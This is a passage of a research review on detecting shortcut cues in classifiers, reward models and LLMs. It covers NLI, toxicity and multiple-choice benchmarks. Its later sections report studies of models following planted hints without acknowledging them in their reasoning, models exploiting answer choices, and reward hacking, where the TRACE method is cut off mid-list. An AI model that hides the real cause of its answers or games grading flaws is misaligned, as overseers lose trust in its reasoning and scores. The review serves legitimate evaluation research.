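| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | 15.0 | Both |
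| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | 7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
| Opposed absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |

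A cue's odds ratio is a poor guide to how much a model relies on it. Sharing more than two words has a modest odds ratio but the largest effect on BERT. The cue in the last row has the highest odds ratio, but its published statistics are consistent with only six examples in the held-out 30%, five of them contradictions. The odds of contradiction would then be 5 to 1 with the cue and about 1 to 2 for the remaining pairs, which gives an odds ratio of about 10.

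Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a strong association in the data does not guarantee reliance. The conclusion is right, but this cue is weak evidence for it. Removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, more than for two of the cues they confirmed. The test failed because it used only 27 edited pairs, which by their estimate gave it a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size. Every pair with this cue also has a negation word in the hypothesis, and BERT reacts to negation words. So the test leaves open whether BERT relies on the cue. The cue in the fourth row is better evidence. It has an odds ratio of 5.4, but removing it from 78 pairs made no detectable difference to RoBERTa (p = 0.91).

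All ten cues passed the screen for both models, including the four that the edits did not confirm for RoBERTa. This may be because examples where cue and label disagree are harder in other ways too, as with the rare "favorite" examples in SNLI.

The search found both word overlap and negation, but the prompt lists word overlap and length ratios among the things the code may compute. Papers from 2018 and 2019 had also described both shortcuts, and GPT-4o's training data very likely included those papers. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the proposal and filter steps with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, its candidates included nine of GPT-4o's ten final cues. That shows the search is repeatable, but the open model was probably trained on the same papers. Neither run tests whether a language model can propose a shortcut that nobody has written about.

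### Identity groups and insults

CivilComments is a collection of online comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. It also has annotations for eight identity groups that a comment may mention. UNMASK didn't use these annotations, but six of its ten final cues contain words for such groups. Together, these cues cover six of the eight groups (Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, White and LGBTQ) but miss male and female.

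A simpler search for the single words most associated with a label did much worse. Its top ten words were all insults, and it recovered none of the eight groups. This is the best evidence that proposals from a language model can find groups that word counts miss.

When GPT-4o removed several cues at once, the edits confirmed all ten cues for both models. Removing words like "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. Removing religious words lowered it by 43.0 points.

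The classifier's reliance on "idiot" is much less clearly a shortcut than its reliance on "Muslim". Insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, and a moderator would want the classifier to react to them. The editor had instructions to keep the comment toxic, so a perfect classifier should still flag the edited version. But if the edit made the insult milder, a lower score may be appropriate, even if a reviewer would still label the comment toxic. The size of the drop therefore doesn't show whether the classifier is using a shortcut.

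### Thirteen sentiment cues with no effect

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. The final cues were words like "excellent", "superb", "worst" and "terrible". Thirteen of the twenty cues appeared in enough reviews to test, and the edits confirmed none of them. The average change in BERT's output was 0.26 percentage points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB.

The paper treats this as the correct outcome, because reviews express sentiment through sentiment words, which makes those words part of the task. But then a good classifier should use them, and a test of reliance should detect that it does. The paper also says elsewhere that the models have learned to ignore these correlations, which would make little sense for classifying film reviews. The same reasoning would also apply to insults in toxic comments, yet insults had the largest effect of all.

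The editor's instructions could explain this more simply. GPT-4o has to remove the listed words without substituting near-synonyms, but it also has to keep a positive review positive, so it expresses the praise in another way. If "an excellent film" becomes "a film I would happily watch again", the review still contains praise, and the classifier still answers "positive" whether or not "excellent" had influenced its answer before.

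A classifier can also have more evidence than it needs, so that deleting a word it uses barely changes its output. Suppose it adds up evidence in log-odds, with "excellent" contributing 1.5 and the rest of a favourable review contributing 4. The probability of "positive" is then 99.6% with the word and 98.2% without it. This 1.4-point drop is below UNMASK's 3-point threshold, although the word multiplies the odds by about 4.5. In a review whose other words cancel out, deleting "excellent" would lower the probability from 82% to 50%. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, so they usually contain plenty of other evidence. SST-2 sentences average only 19, so the result there is probably due more to what the editor inserted.

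The screen, however, gives some evidence that BERT uses the eight cues tested on IMDB. All eight had passed it, which means that BERT called negative reviews positive more often when they contained words like "superb", and called positive reviews negative more often when they contained negative words. Mixed reviews are hard to classify, so these errors don't prove that BERT relies on the cues.

The edits rule out a classifier that only checks for the listed words, because it would have failed once they were removed. To test whether BERT uses "excellent" at all, one could delete the word from short or mixed reviews without replacing it, though the correct label may then change.

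Researchers also disagree on whether sentiment words are legitimate cues. In *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?*, Chan, Amini and El-Assady (2023) use "amazing" as their standard example of a spurious cue, as Gardner and colleagues did. UNMASK's edits only measure how much a model relies on a cue, so they can't resolve this disagreement.

### Cues that code cannot express

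Each UNMASK cue must be a line of code, which suits word lists, lengths and counts. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the search therefore misses shortcuts based on topic, style or meaning.

Chan and colleagues looked for unnamed shortcuts by hand. Their tool picks an SNLI pair that is hard for a model but that at least 75% of annotators label the same way, and shows it beside the most similar pairs with a different label. A person tries to work out what the pairs have in common. This method uses answer labels from several annotators but no shortcut labels, and the person supplies the intended rule.

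Chan and colleagues found several patterns, one of which is that a hypothesis tends to be neutral when it adds a detail. For example, a premise about a woman in a black dress leaves open whether she is carrying a purse. The model they studied also answered "neutral" when the premise was "A man wearing only red pants does a trick on a ladder" and the hypothesis gave him a black shirt. The word "only" makes that a contradiction. Code that recognizes an added detail would be hard to write, but a reader can spot one immediately. The evidence is weaker than UNMASK's because Chan and colleagues were the tool's only users, and they didn't count how often each pattern holds or test it with edits.

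### Searching reward models and judges

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the proposal and filter steps to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models that consists of prompts with answers marked as chosen or rejected. In the safety questions, an apology or refusal phrase in reply to a request for personal information had an odds ratio of 161 in favour of being chosen. In the mathematics questions, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7. In another subset, answers that named a Harry Potter house were more likely to be chosen. In one of the six subsets, none of the 95 candidate cues passed the filter.

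They describe these results as recovering known biases of reward models, but they ran no reward model, so the results only show associations in the data. Several of these associations are also hard to call illegitimate. Refusing to hand over someone's personal information is often the right answer, and a refusal has to use some refusal phrase. In the subset called Focus, answers of more than 300 words were usually the rejected ones. This is the opposite of the length bias researchers usually report, and a reward model that favours long answers would do badly there.

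Other recent work tests the reward models themselves. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to generate possible reasons for a reward model's preferences. For 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B, six candidate biases remained after filtering with counterfactual edits and merging. They include preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language, and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Fifty pairs is a small sample, and a preference for numerical uncertainty could be desirable if the numbers are accurate. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models are sensitive to the order of options and to how closely an answer resembles the writing style of particular language models. Few people would have put that style cue on a checklist, and UNMASK could hardly have expressed it in a line of code.

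*BiasScope* (2026) automates the search for biases in language models that judge other models' answers. Over several rounds, a teacher model rewrites answers so that they show a suspected bias. The number of new biases found levels off, and *BiasScope* takes this as a sign that the search is exhausting the discoverable ones. The number would also level off if the teacher model could no longer suggest new biases, even if others remained.

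### Searching without right answers

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) search for cues in decisions that have no recorded right answer. They asked seven language models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, to decide on job applications, loans and university admissions. Another language model, which did not see the seven models' answers, read 30 of the applications and proposed attributes that might affect the decision. For each attribute, a language model then wrote two versions of each application, one with more of the attribute and one with less.

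Let D⁺ be the number of applications that a model accepts only in the version with more of the attribute, and D⁻ the number that it accepts only in the other version. With n applications,

effect = (D⁺ − D⁻) / n

If the attribute made no difference, random variation in the answers would produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. A significant difference between D⁺ and D⁻, after correction for the number of attributes tested, therefore counts as reliance on the attribute. The test would miss an attribute that helps some applicants and harms as many others.

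This method needs neither answer labels nor shortcut labels, and nobody has to write down the intended rule. It found effects of about 2 to 6 percentage points. For example, QwQ-32B was 4 points more likely to invite an applicant who spoke Spanish, though the job description did not mention languages. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone. Nobody had proposed these cues by hand. The search also recovered effects of gender and race that earlier work had found on the same job applications, and all of them favored women and minority applicants. (The search kept only attributes that the models rarely cited in their stated reasoning, so it passed over many other effects.)

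The editor is again the weak point, because it may change more than the intended attribute. A language model checked each pair of versions for other differences, and this check removed 42% of the proposed attributes. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that some flawed edits may have passed. For instance, an edit that improves an applicant's English may also make the applicant seem better organized.

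Arcuschin and colleagues' evidence shows only that a model relies on an attribute. Their method does not measure whether formal applicants repay their loans more often, so it can't show whether formality predicts the right answer anywhere. They leave it to the user to decide which factors are legitimate, and describe each finding as a candidate for an audit. The method can also find only attributes that the proposing model generates. The researchers suggest adding proposals from experts, but this would help only with attributes the experts already suspect.

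### Explanations of single predictions

Another way to look for an unnamed cue is to examine what a model responded to in a particular input. Heatmaps, for example, highlight the parts of an input that most affected the output.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three types of explanation on image classifiers: heatmaps, rankings of the training examples that most influenced a prediction, and concept methods, which measure how much a prediction depends on an idea the user specifies. The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, detected arthritis in knees, or identified dog breeds.

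To know what an explanation ought to reveal, Adebayo and colleagues planted a cue in one class of training images: a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then added the cue to images of other classes. They counted a model as relying on the cue if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the cue's class, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched for every cue they tested. The researchers therefore knew what the cue was and which models relied on it, and withheld this only from the hypothetical user of the explanations.

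When they looked for the tag, heatmaps highlighted it even for models that ignored it. The table shows, for dog breeds, how closely each kind of heatmap matched one that marks only the tag. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Heatmap method | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
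| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Seeing the tag highlighted therefore reveals very little about whether the model uses it. The separation was better for bone age (0.65 to 0.81 compared with 0.46 to 0.61), but still far from clear. Concept methods gave fewer false alarms, but they require the user to name the concept. Heatmaps and concept methods both worked poorly on the blurred background. Training-example rankings responded to all three cues, but only a user who already knew the cue could pick the right images to inspect.

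To simulate a user who doesn't know the cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations for clean and shortcut-using models on ordinary images without the cue. If the explanations look alike, nothing would alert the user. In the bone-age task with the tag as the cue, three of the four heatmap methods had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. But the user would have only one model and no clean model to compare it with.

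They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier relied on a planted cue and participants did not know about possible cues, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types. When participants did know, only the concept method lowered the median to 2. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Training-example rankings also lowered the median for clean models to 3, so some of this caution was indiscriminate.

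### Whether the information is there but hidden

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations contain more information than people can see. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to predict which kind of model an explanation came from, and tested it on the remaining 60 models, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

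Overall accuracy ranged from 57% to 100%, depending on the cue, the type of explanation and the dataset. It was highest, at 99% to 100%, for heatmaps of simple three-dimensional shapes. The classifier succeeded even on images that lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class, where a person sees nothing unusual in the heatmap.

This result answers the claim that the explanations hold no information about an unknown cue, but it doesn't give a way to find one. The classifier needed 140 labelled models, half of which relied on the cue, so whoever trained it had to know the cue already. To show that the approach works for unknown cues, Cardozo and colleagues would have to train the classifier on some cues and test it on others.

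### Planted words in text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on text. They inserted invented words into film reviews and Wikipedia comments so that these words determined the label. In the simplest version, a single word determined the label. In another, the word counted only if a second word also appeared, and in a third, the order of two words determined the label. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network, on a mix of original and altered texts.

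They checked that the models had learned the rule. These models scored at least 99.7% on altered test texts, while models trained only on the original texts scored 50%. They scored each explanation by its precision, the share of its one or two highest-ranked words that were planted.

| Method and model | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
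| Gradient × input, BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gradient (L2 norm), LSTM | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient (L2 norm), BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

In tests on IMDB reviews, one method scored perfectly on one-word cues but found only about a third of the words in a slightly more complex cue in the same model. The L2 gradient method worked very well for BERT but missed about half of the two-word cues in the LSTM. Averaging the components of BERT's gradients instead of taking the gradients' length cut precision on one-word cues from 0.99 to about 0.4.

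Explanations can find some planted cues in text, a better result than Adebayo and colleagues had with images. But the measure assumes that the researcher knows how many words to look at, and highlighting two words does not show that their order matters. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could work out even a simple rule about position from a dozen highlighted texts.

These experiments used small image classifiers, LSTMs and BERT. Today's language models are far larger and usually write many words before they answer, so neither the successes nor the failures will necessarily apply to them.

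### What planted shortcuts can show about a detector

Nobody knows how many cues a search on natural data misses, but researchers can plant cues and measure the share that the search finds. Arcuschin and colleagues did this by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favor or penalize certain attributes and not to mention them. Their method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%) and identified the right direction for all 34. If the 40 were independent, the 95% interval would be about 71% to 93%. Clean models can be used to count false alarms, since anything a detector flags in them is one.

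Tests with planted cues are most informative when a method fails. If a heatmap misses a blurred background that decides 85% of a model's predictions, we have little reason to trust it to reveal a subtler cue. Success is much weaker evidence that a method will find unknown shortcuts, because planted cues are easier to find in several respects.

One difference between planted and natural shortcuts is strength. Bastings and colleagues' invented words completely determined the label, and the models' predictions followed them almost without exception. In MNLI, a negation word has an odds ratio of 2.9, and removing it changes BERT's probability by 8 points. A detector with perfect precision on the invented words can still miss a cue this weak.

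Planted cues are also separate from the task. An invented word has no meaning, so deleting it doesn't change the correct answer, and a model clearly shouldn't use it. Natural cues such as "not", "idiot" or a formal tone do carry meaning, and UNMASK's results on sentiment show how hard it is to remove such a cue without changing the meaning.

A planted cue can also have a different origin from a natural bias, which comes from training and may affect only some kinds of application. Gemma's hidden biases came from an instruction. All six misses in that check came from the step that drops attributes a model cites in its reasoning, not from failing to propose the right attribute, which is the most likely way to miss a natural shortcut.

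Researchers could make the check harder by planting cues made of ordinary words, with a correlation of 60% or 70%, and by having one team choose the cues and another run the search. That would give a better estimate of how many shortcuts of those kinds a method misses. The estimate would still leave out the kinds of shortcuts the first team did not think of.

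## Correct answers from incomplete questions

A search for shortcuts can find only the cues that a person or a model proposes, but partial-input tests can detect shortcuts without a proposed cue. A researcher removes a part of each item that should be needed to answer it, such as the premise of an NLI pair or the question above a set of answer choices, and checks whether a model still beats guessing. If it does, something in the remaining part predicts the right answer.

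The test needs answer labels to score the model, but not shortcut labels. It also requires knowing one fact about the intended rule, that the answer depends on the missing part. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in NLI data, notes that a good score on partial input doesn't show which cue the model used.

### From missing premises to missing questions

In the original version, researchers train a new model on shortened items and test it on other shortened items. The best-known example is Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier from 2018. *Beyond Leaderboards* reports that Kaushik and Lipton trained reading comprehension models on parts of the input in the same year, and that these models beat the best full-input models on several datasets.

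Large language models can answer multiple-choice questions better than chance without seeing the question, and they need no special training to do it. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) showed 12 models only the answer choices for 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% of ARC right, where guessing would give about 25%. Adding "I don't know" as a choice lowered scores by a few points, but they stayed above chance.

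Each model answered with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gives 36 comparisons. When models saw only the answer choices, reasoning improved accuracy in 15 of them. When models also saw the question, reasoning improved accuracy in 27 comparisons according to the paper's introduction, while its results section reports 25 significant improvements. Perhaps two improvements were not significant, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. By either count, reasoning helped more often when models had the question. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy without the question only slightly.

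### Why a high score does not show that a model ignores the question

Critics of a benchmark often argue along these lines:

1. A model answers many items correctly without the question.
2. The choices alone are therefore enough to answer those items.
3. So when the model has the question, it ignores it and answers from the choices.

The third step doesn't follow. Suppose a model gets 50% right from the choices alone and 95% right with the question. Adding the question must have changed the answer from wrong to right on at least 45% of the items. On the rest, the model may have used the question, the choices or both, and the two scores would be the same in each case. The prompts also differ. Balepur and colleagues told the models to use "any strategy necessary", so their test measures how well models can guess when asked to, and models may not normally answer this way.

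In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested the third step directly. They trained one RoBERTa model on only the hypotheses in SNLI and another on full premise-hypothesis pairs. The first model got 70% right and the second got 91%. They then collected items that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, since those were the most likely to contain cues. They rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct answer changed, and left the hypothesis as it was.

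For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer. The table shows how often the full-input model gave the new correct answer. Each row covers 50 items.

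| Original answer | New answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

The model clearly used the premise. But the paper's claim that accuracy was consistently above 70% does not hold for the third row, where the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 56%. This could be because hypotheses with an added detail tend to be neutral, as Chan and colleagues observed, and the edit leaves the detail in place. The "they don't" in the title is too strong, because a model can use the premise and still give too much weight to a cue in the hypothesis.

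Editing by hand is slow. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) instead replaced each premise with one from another item chosen at random. Two unrelated sentences are neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. This sensitivity test compares the model's predictions before and after the swap, so the score needs no answer labels. The researchers checked 50 swaps by hand in each of ten datasets, including some for other tasks with two-part inputs, and found that the answer should have changed in 92% to 100% of them.

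They found that reliance on partial input depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3 changed its answer less often when the prompt contained more worked examples, even though its ordinary accuracy rose. But the test is fairly easy to pass, because a random premise is usually about a different topic. A model could detect the mismatch without understanding either sentence.

The same distinction matters when language models judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a test that moves a cue within the record of the agent's actions but leaves the error in place, so any change in the verdict must come from moving the cue.

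### Why a low score does not show that a test is clean

A cue can also involve both parts of an item. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed an NLI dataset in which every premise contains one of the code words A, C and E, and every hypothesis contains B, D or F. The pair of code words determines the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
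|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with every label, so it gives no information about the label by itself. If the code words are the only usable cue, a premise-only or hypothesis-only model gets a third of the items right. A model that sees both the premise and the hypothesis can get every item right by memorizing nine pairs of code words, without understanding any of the sentences. Eisenstein's balanced restaurant reviews have the same structure, since neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself.

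Feng and colleagues also found a milder case in real data. A BERT model got 70.1% of SNLI right from the hypothesis alone, and 74.6% when it also had the last noun of the premise. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model got wrong, which researchers had been calling "hard". With the noun "camera", for instance, the model correctly answered that "The young boy is crying" contradicts the premise; people in the training photographs often smile at cameras.

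A low score may also mean only that the tested model was too weak to use the cues. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used 11,990 four-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each item eight times, seeing only the choices in random order, and Ovcharov discarded the items it got right at least five times. Random guessing would get five or more right on 2.7% of items. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

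A preference for one position can imitate this kind of success. If p_j is how often a model picks position j, and g_j is how often the right answer is there, the preference alone earns

habit score = p_A·g_A + p_B·g_B + p_C·g_C + p_D·g_D

Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the items. Its tendency to choose A therefore explains almost all of its 29.2% score.

| Model | Score without the question | Habit score | Excess (points) |
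|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

The exam has been public since July 2024, so the newer models may have seen it in training. To check, Ovcharov hid one of the wrong choices and asked the models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, but it was no better at answering those items without the question. This makes memorization an unlikely explanation, though the check would not detect a model that remembers only the right answers.

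Rewriting the wrong choices did not solve the problem either. When Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers to other questions, Sonnet's score without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. A score that far below chance is also a sign of a cue, because guessing among the choices Sonnet didn't pick would work better than guessing among all of them.

LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, had no such problem. Its choices are references like "i and iii" to statements in the question, and GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8% without the question. This format rules out cues in the choices alone, but not cues that also involve the question.

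### Inferring the missing question

Some of this success may come from knowledge that the exam is meant to test. One Ukrainian item is about what a person under 14 may do independently. The right choice is "Perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong choice replaces "minor" with "various", which is not the wording of the law. A model that has learned the civil code can reject that choice without the question. Ovcharov did not test lawyers without the question, so nobody knows how well they would do.

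Balepur and colleagues looked for such strategies in 180 pieces of reasoning that three models wrote about ARC items when shown only the answer choices. The models recalled facts, ruled out false choices ("Spiders eat insects, not grass"), noted what several choices had in common, and guessed the missing question. They also used shallow cues. For example, one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

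When the reasoning included a guess at the question, the guess matched the real question in 83% of cases where the answer was right and 9% of cases where it was wrong. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

This gap would appear if models infer the question and then answer it. It would also appear if they pick a choice for a shallow reason and then invent a question to fit, because a question invented to fit the right choice is more likely to match the real one. The figures can't distinguish between these two orders of events, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen the benchmarks, though no guess repeated a question exactly.

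Editing the choices gives more direct evidence. One ARC item asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat): a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given the choices without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, on the grounds that the other objects belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, it chose the bottle. This is only one item, but the model's answer changed as expected from its stated reason.

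### How BenchMarker separates shortcuts from inference

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into an automatic check. Three models answer each item from its answer choices alone and guess the question, and GPT-5 judges whether the guess means the same as the real question. The check flags an item as having a shortcut only if the models answer it correctly and their guess does not match.

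For example, suppose the choices are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for that reason. The method requires answer labels and the original questions, but no list of cues.

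On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models got 83% right from the choices alone, but the check flagged only 6% of the items. BenchMarker concludes that choices-only accuracy overstates the problem. GPT-5's judgements about matching questions agreed with a human annotator's on 82% of 271 items, compared with 64% for always answering "not flawed".

The 6% figure probably underestimates how many items contain a usable cue. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites an analysis by Turner and Kurzeja in which a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no rules, got almost 80% of TruthfulQA right without seeing the questions. A decision tree can't infer a missing question, so the choices must contain strong surface cues. BenchMarker will not flag such an item if the models can also state the missing question. They might remember it, since Balepur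 and colleagues found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online.

The check can also wrongly flag items that models answer through knowledge or luck. A model that rejects three choices because they are factually false has used real knowledge, but it may still guess the wrong question. If three models guess independently among four choices, at least two will be right on 16% of items, and the questions they invent will seldom match the original ones. BenchMarker flagged 12% of MMLU, and much of that could be due to chance.

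Looser rules are more likely to count lucky guesses. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) examines a rule that flags a question about an image if any of five models answers it correctly without the image. The rule flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, but it would have flagged 70% if all five models had guessed at random. Ovcharov's eight attempts per item make lucky successes much rarer.

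If models use these shortcuts even when they have the question, they should do better on the items BenchMarker flagged. Ten models were on average no more accurate on flagged items in 11 of the 12 benchmarks, and removing those items left the models' ranking unchanged. However, the flagged items may be harder in other ways, which could hide a benefit. The exception was SuperGPQA, where accuracy was 53% on flagged items and 47% on the rest. On the same benchmark, the 2025 study found that GPT-5 Mini and two other models, without reasoning, did about as well from the choices alone as with the question.

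### Withholding the choices instead

Researchers can also keep the question and remove the answer choices. Raman and colleagues compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without choices, using questions whose answers a program could grade. This method requires answer labels, but researchers do not have to name a cue. It assumes that a model that can solve a problem should not need to see the answer in a list.

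Some improvement is to be expected from guessing. If a model answers a share F of the questions correctly without choices, and guesses among k choices on the rest, its multiple-choice score should be F + (1 − F)/k. Raman and colleagues call anything beyond this exploitation:

E = M − [F + (1 − F)/k]

where M is the actual multiple-choice score. For example, a model that gets 60% without choices should get 70% with four choices. If it gets 90%, E is 20 points.

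Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the answer choices before reasoning, though OpenAI's o3 had less room to improve because it scored 77% without them. Nearly every model scored higher than guessing would explain. Picking the choice closest to a wrong result explained only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model needed the choices to answer correctly.

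How much of this is a shortcut is debatable. Answer choices can clarify what form the answer should take, and substituting each one into an equation is a sound way to solve it. The free-text grading was also strict, since it marked some numerical answers wrong for having too many digits. But a score that depends on answer choices is a poor guide to how a model will answer open questions. A study cited by Raman and colleagues found that only 7.2% of real user requests resembled multiple-choice questions.

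They also put the option "No other option is correct" in every list, worded that way rather than as "none of the above" because the order was random. It replaced the right answer in one question out of k and a wrong answer in the others. Without the question, reasoning models outscored other models by 12.6 points on the ordinary choices, but by only 5.3 points when this option was included. One reason is that the reasoning models chose it 56% of the time, often on the grounds that the question might be a trick.

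In another version, models solved each problem before seeing the answer choices. Most scored 2 to 15 points lower when "none of the above" could replace the right answer. When the right answer was missing, DeepSeek-R1 70B chose "none of the above" only 58% of the time. Some of its failures are probably ordinary mistakes, since a model that has miscalculated may find its wrong result among the choices. But the drop suggests that models often use the choices to correct or replace their own answers.

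Adding more and harder wrong choices did not reliably stop models from answering correctly without seeing the question. MMLU-Pro has ten choices per question instead of MMLU's four, yet with only the choices shown, and after adjusting for chance, reasoning models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than other models did on MMLU.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tries a different remedy by pooling the choices from several questions into one list. On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions with four choices each, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 88.7% to 81.2%. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest, a score of 88.7% would mean it knew 84.9%, so losing every lucky guess would explain only about half of the drop. The other half could come from losing cues in the original choices or from the difficulty of searching a longer list.

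## Signs of shortcut use while a model reasons

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, but reading it may not reveal a shortcut. A model can pick an answer because of a cue and then write a plausible derivation that leads to it. This may have happened when Balepur and colleagues' models guessed the missing question.

### Hints that models follow without mentioning

Researchers plant hints to measure how often a model's written reasoning leaves out the real cause of its answer. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave eleven models graduate-level science questions with metadata that named a wrong answer. They tested each model on 60 questions that it usually got right. They counted how often the model gave the planted answer without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it gave that answer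 when there was no hint.

The difference was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5, or about 23 of the 60 questions. It was only 3 points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B, or about two questions, which could easily be chance.

In one version, the hint was a formula such as (X + D) mod 4, with letters standing for numbers, so following it took some work. Following the hint without acknowledging it fell close to zero for most models, but stayed at 17 points for Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different kind of puzzle. Models that followed these hints mostly wrote out the calculation. Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether the models that ignored a hint were unable to decode it or less inclined to use it.

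This kind of test needs answer labels and a cue planted by the researchers. Even then, the result depends on what counts as acknowledging the cue. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for keywords in 10,506 cases where one of 12 open models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of cases the keywords appeared in the model's private reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. But the keywords included "sequence", "source" and "evaluation", which can occur in an ordinary solution, and the search would miss a paraphrase. The true share of unacknowledged hints could therefore be higher or lower than 11.8%. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares two automatic ways of judging whether reasoning was faithful, which gave faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

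When the shortcut is unknown, researchers can't search the text for a particular hint. Two recent methods instead measure how early the answer becomes available, without examining the content of the reasoning.

### How TRACE works

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, study reward hacking, in which a model in training earns its reward through a flaw in the task or the grading. Their method, TRACE, rests on the idea that exploiting the flaw takes less work than solving the problem. It has five steps:

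1. The model answers a question as usual, and the researchers keep its chain of thought.
2. They cut the chain at several points, for example after a quarter and after half of the text.
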